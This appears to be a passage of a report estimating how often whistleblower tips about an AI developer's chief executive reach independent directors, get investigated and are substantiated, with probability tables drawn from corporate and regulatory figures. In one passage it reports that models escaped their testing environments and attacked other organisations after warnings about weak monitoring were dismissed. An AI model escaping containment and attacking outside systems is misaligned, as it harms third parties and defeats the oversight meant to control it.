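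Two less powerful people have also described going to OpenAI's board, though neither was mainly accusing Altman. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast on which Koch appeared, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and thought the safety measures were ineffective. He says OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme for taking his concerns to the board, although he had also consulted friends outside the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent directors a memo about weak security and lost his job in 2024. He says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason, but press reports at the time said the company had fired him for allegedly leaking information.

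## What the figures predict for a tip about an AI developer's chief executive

No AI developer publishes counts of reports about its executives, so any prediction has to use rates from elsewhere. This assumes that other companies are a fair comparison, that executive fraud resembles the misconduct people fear at AI developers (misusing a powerful model, or lying about how safe it is), and that we can adjust the rates for ordinary reports to fit a chief executive. None of these assumptions fully holds, and the third has the least evidence.

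### Whether other companies are a fair comparison

An AI developer usually has the same basic structure as other companies, so a tip about its chief executive raises the same conflict of interest.

Much of the corporate evidence comes from large listed companies. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, surveyed 134 companies about the reports they received in the year to June 2025. Unlisted companies received a median of 0.09 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.26 at listed ones, and the gap persisted among companies of similar size. Figures from listed companies may therefore be too optimistic for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still planning to list their shares in November 2026, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. A US listing would bring them under the Sarbanes-Oxley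 Act, but its rules on complaints wouldn't cover most safety concerns.

Companies also differ so much that an average predicts little about any one of them. ASIC asked companies what share of their in-scope reports (those that qualify for legal protection) they had substantiated. Among roughly 40 companies with at least five such reports, about half had substantiated 20% or less, and four had substantiated more than half. ASIC did not verify the companies' figures.

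The chief executive of an AI developer may also have unusual leverage over the board. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to resign en masse. Few boards face such a threat, and directors who remember it may want stronger proof before they act. This is a judgement based on one case.

### Whether fraud resembles misuse of a model or a false safety statement

False statements about safety are fairly similar to accounting fraud. An investigator can compare what the chief executive told the public with what the company's tests found, much as an auditor compares published accounts with the ledger. In the Chemours case, investigators could check figures that, according to The D&O Diary, determined the departing executives' annual stock and bonus awards.

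California's SB 53 now also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee, not just safety staff, who reports such a statement to the authorities.

Secret misuse of a model is harder to compare with fraud. If a chief executive had two engineers use an unreleased model to break into a competitor's network, no money would leave the company, so its auditors would have little to find, and the competitor might never notice. Detection would depend even more on the engineers speaking up. LawAI points out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. The break-in would still be a crime, but SB 53's special reporting channel might not cover it.

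Fraud statistics are of little use for predicting what happens to a tip about a decision that is reckless but legal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help the AI staff who signed the 2024 public letter, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The warning was good, but an investigator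 might still have found that nobody had broken a rule.

### Whether we can adjust ordinary rates for rank

A simple adjustment would multiply the rates for ordinary reports by a factor for rank. Surveys provide such factors for reporting and retaliation, but not for the company's decisions to investigate and substantiate, so any factor for those decisions would be a guess.

Rank may also affect whether a tip is investigated differently from whether it is substantiated. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, asked 79 heads of internal audit and their deputies to assess reports of false accounting. In some reports, the alleged culprits had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which reflected badly on internal audit. The auditors found those reports less credible but devoted more resources to investigating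 them. If directors react similarly to an allegation about a chief executive they appointed, they might doubt it and still investigate it thoroughly. However, the experiment tested embarrassment rather than rank, and directors may behave differently from auditors.

### What could lower the odds

Few people may know what a chief executive did, and tighter security could leave even fewer. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI staff had long worried that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. It had another reason to do so after US prosecutors charged one of its engineers in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

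Such restrictions make spying harder, but they also mean fewer people could notice an executive's misconduct or confirm a colleague's account of it. The experiments in *Reject or Protect?* suggest that losing that confirmation would weaken a tip, but how much this matters at AI developers is a matter of judgement.

Wealth tied up in company shares could also keep witnesses quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed more fraud where they could earn a reward for it, so shares that would lose value in a scandal probably discourage reporting. The direct evidence from AI developers is mostly anecdotal, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's case. Once someone has submitted a tip, share ownership matters mainly because it could discourage the other witnesses investigators need to interview.

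Recent dismissals may make those witnesses more cautious. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating OpenAI. Another says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. All three dispute OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who believe the researchers may hesitate to help an outside investigator.

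### What could raise the odds

Access logs could provide evidence without relying on frightened witnesses. In the recording-device case, according to a court filing, the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Similar records might show that a chief executive had opened a failed test result before telling the board that the model had passed. But logs would help little if the investigator needed the chief executive's permission to see them. Logs that the chief executive's staff maintain could also be as ineffective against executives as other internal controls.

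AI researchers can often judge technical evidence for themselves and find another job if they lose theirs. Being able to change jobs may make them more willing to report misconduct, or they may simply leave. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City lawmakers in October 2026 that AI companies were being "extremely reckless", according to Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He was warning about the industry rather than reporting an executive.

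Public attention makes a tip riskier to ignore. It may also make managers more wary of creating records. Stubben and Welch note that management may see a reporting system as a liability because a court could demand its contents.

Outside assessors give staff another place to report concerns. Koch notes that Altman has called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. However, evaluators mostly examine models and have no authority over a chief executive. Outsourcing doesn't clearly improve ordinary investigations either. After accounting for company size, ASIC found no significant difference in substantiation rates between companies that outsourced investigations and those that didn't. Companies that outsourced took an average of 62 days, compared with 40 for those that didn't.

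California has also made it easier for some safety staff to challenge retaliation in court. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

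### A step-by-step estimate

Once someone has reported the chief executive, three things must happen for the report to end in a finding. The report must reach someone who is free to act because the chief executive doesn't control their job or pay, that person must open an investigation, and the investigation must substantiate the allegation. The overall chance is the product of the chances of these steps, provided each is calculated only from tips that reached that step.

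Assumed inputs give a very wide range of estimates. A pessimist might assume a 0.5 chance that a tip reaches someone free to act, a 0.2 chance that it is then investigated, and a 0.3 chance that the investigation substantiates it, which gives a 3% overall chance of substantiation. An optimist might choose 0.9, 0.8 and 0.45, which gives about 32%. The investigation rate accounts for most of the gap, since it differs by a factor of 4, compared with 1.8 for reaching someone free to act and 1.5 for substantiation.

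We can replace some of these guesses with better values. Nobody has published a measured value for any of these steps at an AI developer, so each input below is either borrowed (measured somewhere else) or assumed:

| Step | Low | Central | High | Overall chance if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches someone free to act | 0.36 (borrowed) | 0.5 (borrowed) | 0.9 (assumed) | 5.4% to 13.5% |
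| Investigated | 0.2 (borrowed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.8 (borrowed) | 3% to 12% |
| Substantiated | 0.24 (borrowed) | 0.3 (borrowed) | 0.44 (borrowed) | 6% to 11% |

The central values give an overall chance of 7.5%.

The low and central values for the first step come from ACFE and The IIA. The audit committee helped oversee 36% of hotline programmes and the full board 14%, so one or both helped oversee between 36% and 50%. These figures are only a rough substitute, because a committee that oversees a hotline may see only quarterly totals, and a determined reporter can write to a director directly. For the high value, we assume that SB 53's duty to share reports with directors every quarter works well. That duty applies only to large developers, and in January 2026 LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to qualify.

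The low and high values for the investigation rate are close to the US defence inspectors' rates for senior officials, which were 19% in 2016 to 2018 and 84% in 2008 to 2010. The central value is the midpoint. The low value for the substantiation rate is ASIC's average, the central value is about the rate the inspectors recorded from 2013 to 2018, and the high value is NAVEX's median for ordinary reports.

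The high values for investigation and substantiation are unlikely to occur together, because the inspectors' substantiation rate was much lower in the years when they investigated most complaints.

We can check the estimate without using an investigation rate. The inspectors substantiated between 6% and 12% of all complaints about senior officials. Those complaints had already reached an inspector, so we multiply by the 0.5 chance of reaching someone free to act, which gives 3% to 6%. ASIC describes its 24% as a share of investigated reports in one place and of all in-scope reports in another. If the second description is correct, the same calculation gives 12%. The central estimate falls between these results, but an estimate of 32% would require a developer to handle accusations against its chief executive better than most Australian companies handle ordinary reports.

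When each figure is varied alone, the investigation rate changes the result most, by a factor of 4. In practice, investigating four times as many tips would produce about four times as many findings if officers drop tips out of fear, regardless of merit, but only about 1.7 times as many if they screen tips as the inspectors did. In the second case, getting the tip to someone free to act would matter more than the investigation rate, since it can change the result by a factor of 2.5. Sending tips straight to independent directors would help in both cases.

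Some tips are false, so a 7.5% chance of a finding doesn't mean that companies suppress the other 92.5% of tips. If half of tips were true and investigators never confirmed a false one, a true tip would have a 15% chance of a finding. In the formula, tips that never reach someone free to act have no chance of a finding. If one in 20 of those led to a finding anyway, the overall estimate would rise to 10%.

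### Why several reporters help less than expected

If five people each have a 7.5% chance of success, independent chances would give them a 32% chance that at least one report leads to a finding. But reports about the same executive usually share some of the same obstacles:

| What the five reports share | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| The recipient | 28% |
| The recipient and the decision to investigate | 21% |
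| The recipient, the decision and the evidence | 7.5% |

In the second row, all five reports go to the same recipient, who has a 50% chance of being free to act, so even 100 reports could not raise the overall chance above 50%. If the decision to investigate is shared, the limit is 25%.

Years of security warnings at OpenAI may illustrate the problem. AsiaOne reports that several employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. If that was management's reason for not acting on one warning, it would have applied to the others too. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one source said a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. The warnings may have contributed to the reassignment, but it came after at least one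 serious incident.

Additional reports also add less when they rely on the same evidence. Much of the supporting material in the 2023 memo about Altman came from one executive, so the memo and her account were less independent of each other than two separate complaints would have been.

Extra reporters can still help by confirming each other's accounts, which raises the chance of an investigation. The table leaves this out, so it probably understates the value of reporters who saw different things. A second reporter will probably help most by bringing new evidence or going to a different director.

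### What a developer's published counts would show

If developers published counts by the rank of the accused, we could start to test these estimates. For every 100 tips about senior executives, the counts should look roughly like this:

| | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach someone free to act | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Investigated | 10 | 25 | 72 |
| Substantiated | 3 | 7 or 8 | 32 |
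| Substantiation rate | 30% | 30% | 45% |

Because the substantiation rate is identical in the pessimistic and central cases, the number of investigations would be much more informative.

A developer could also compare its total number of reports with those of other companies. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, while the median in ASIC's survey is 0.22. At those rates, a developer with 5,000 employees would log between 11 and 83 reports a year, about people of any rank. Only two of the 53 companies in ASIC's survey with at least 5,000 employees received none. A developer of that size that logged none would have reason to doubt that staff trust the channel or that managers record what they hear.

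Tips about senior executives would be far rarer. If they made up 2% of reports (an assumption), a developer with 83 reports would receive one or two a year, too few to calculate a meaningful rate. Six developers of that size might together receive about ten. The chance of no findings among those ten would be only 2% under the optimistic inputs, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.3% under the pessimistic ones. A year of pooled data could therefore rule out one extreme, but distinguishing 3% from 7.5% would take much longer.

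An independent, anonymous staff survey could detect unlogged tips by counting how many people had reported a senior executive in the past year. If it found many more reports than the company had logged, that would support the pessimistic estimate.

Closing times could also help show whether a developer is suppressing tips about its executives. In ASIC's survey, companies that took less than three weeks on average to complete investigations substantiated 15% of in-scope reports, compared with 26% to 33% at slower companies. This is weak evidence, because only four companies were that fast. Still, we would expect a developer that suppressed tips about executives to close them faster than similar tips about junior staff, whereas thorough investigations of powerful people should take longer.

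Developers could also compare how often people leave within a year of reporting an executive with how often they leave within a year of reporting a colleague. If retaliation is 2 to 2.6 times as common after reports about senior leaders, as in the US surveys, people who report executives should leave noticeably more often. If independent directors protect them well, the difference should be small.
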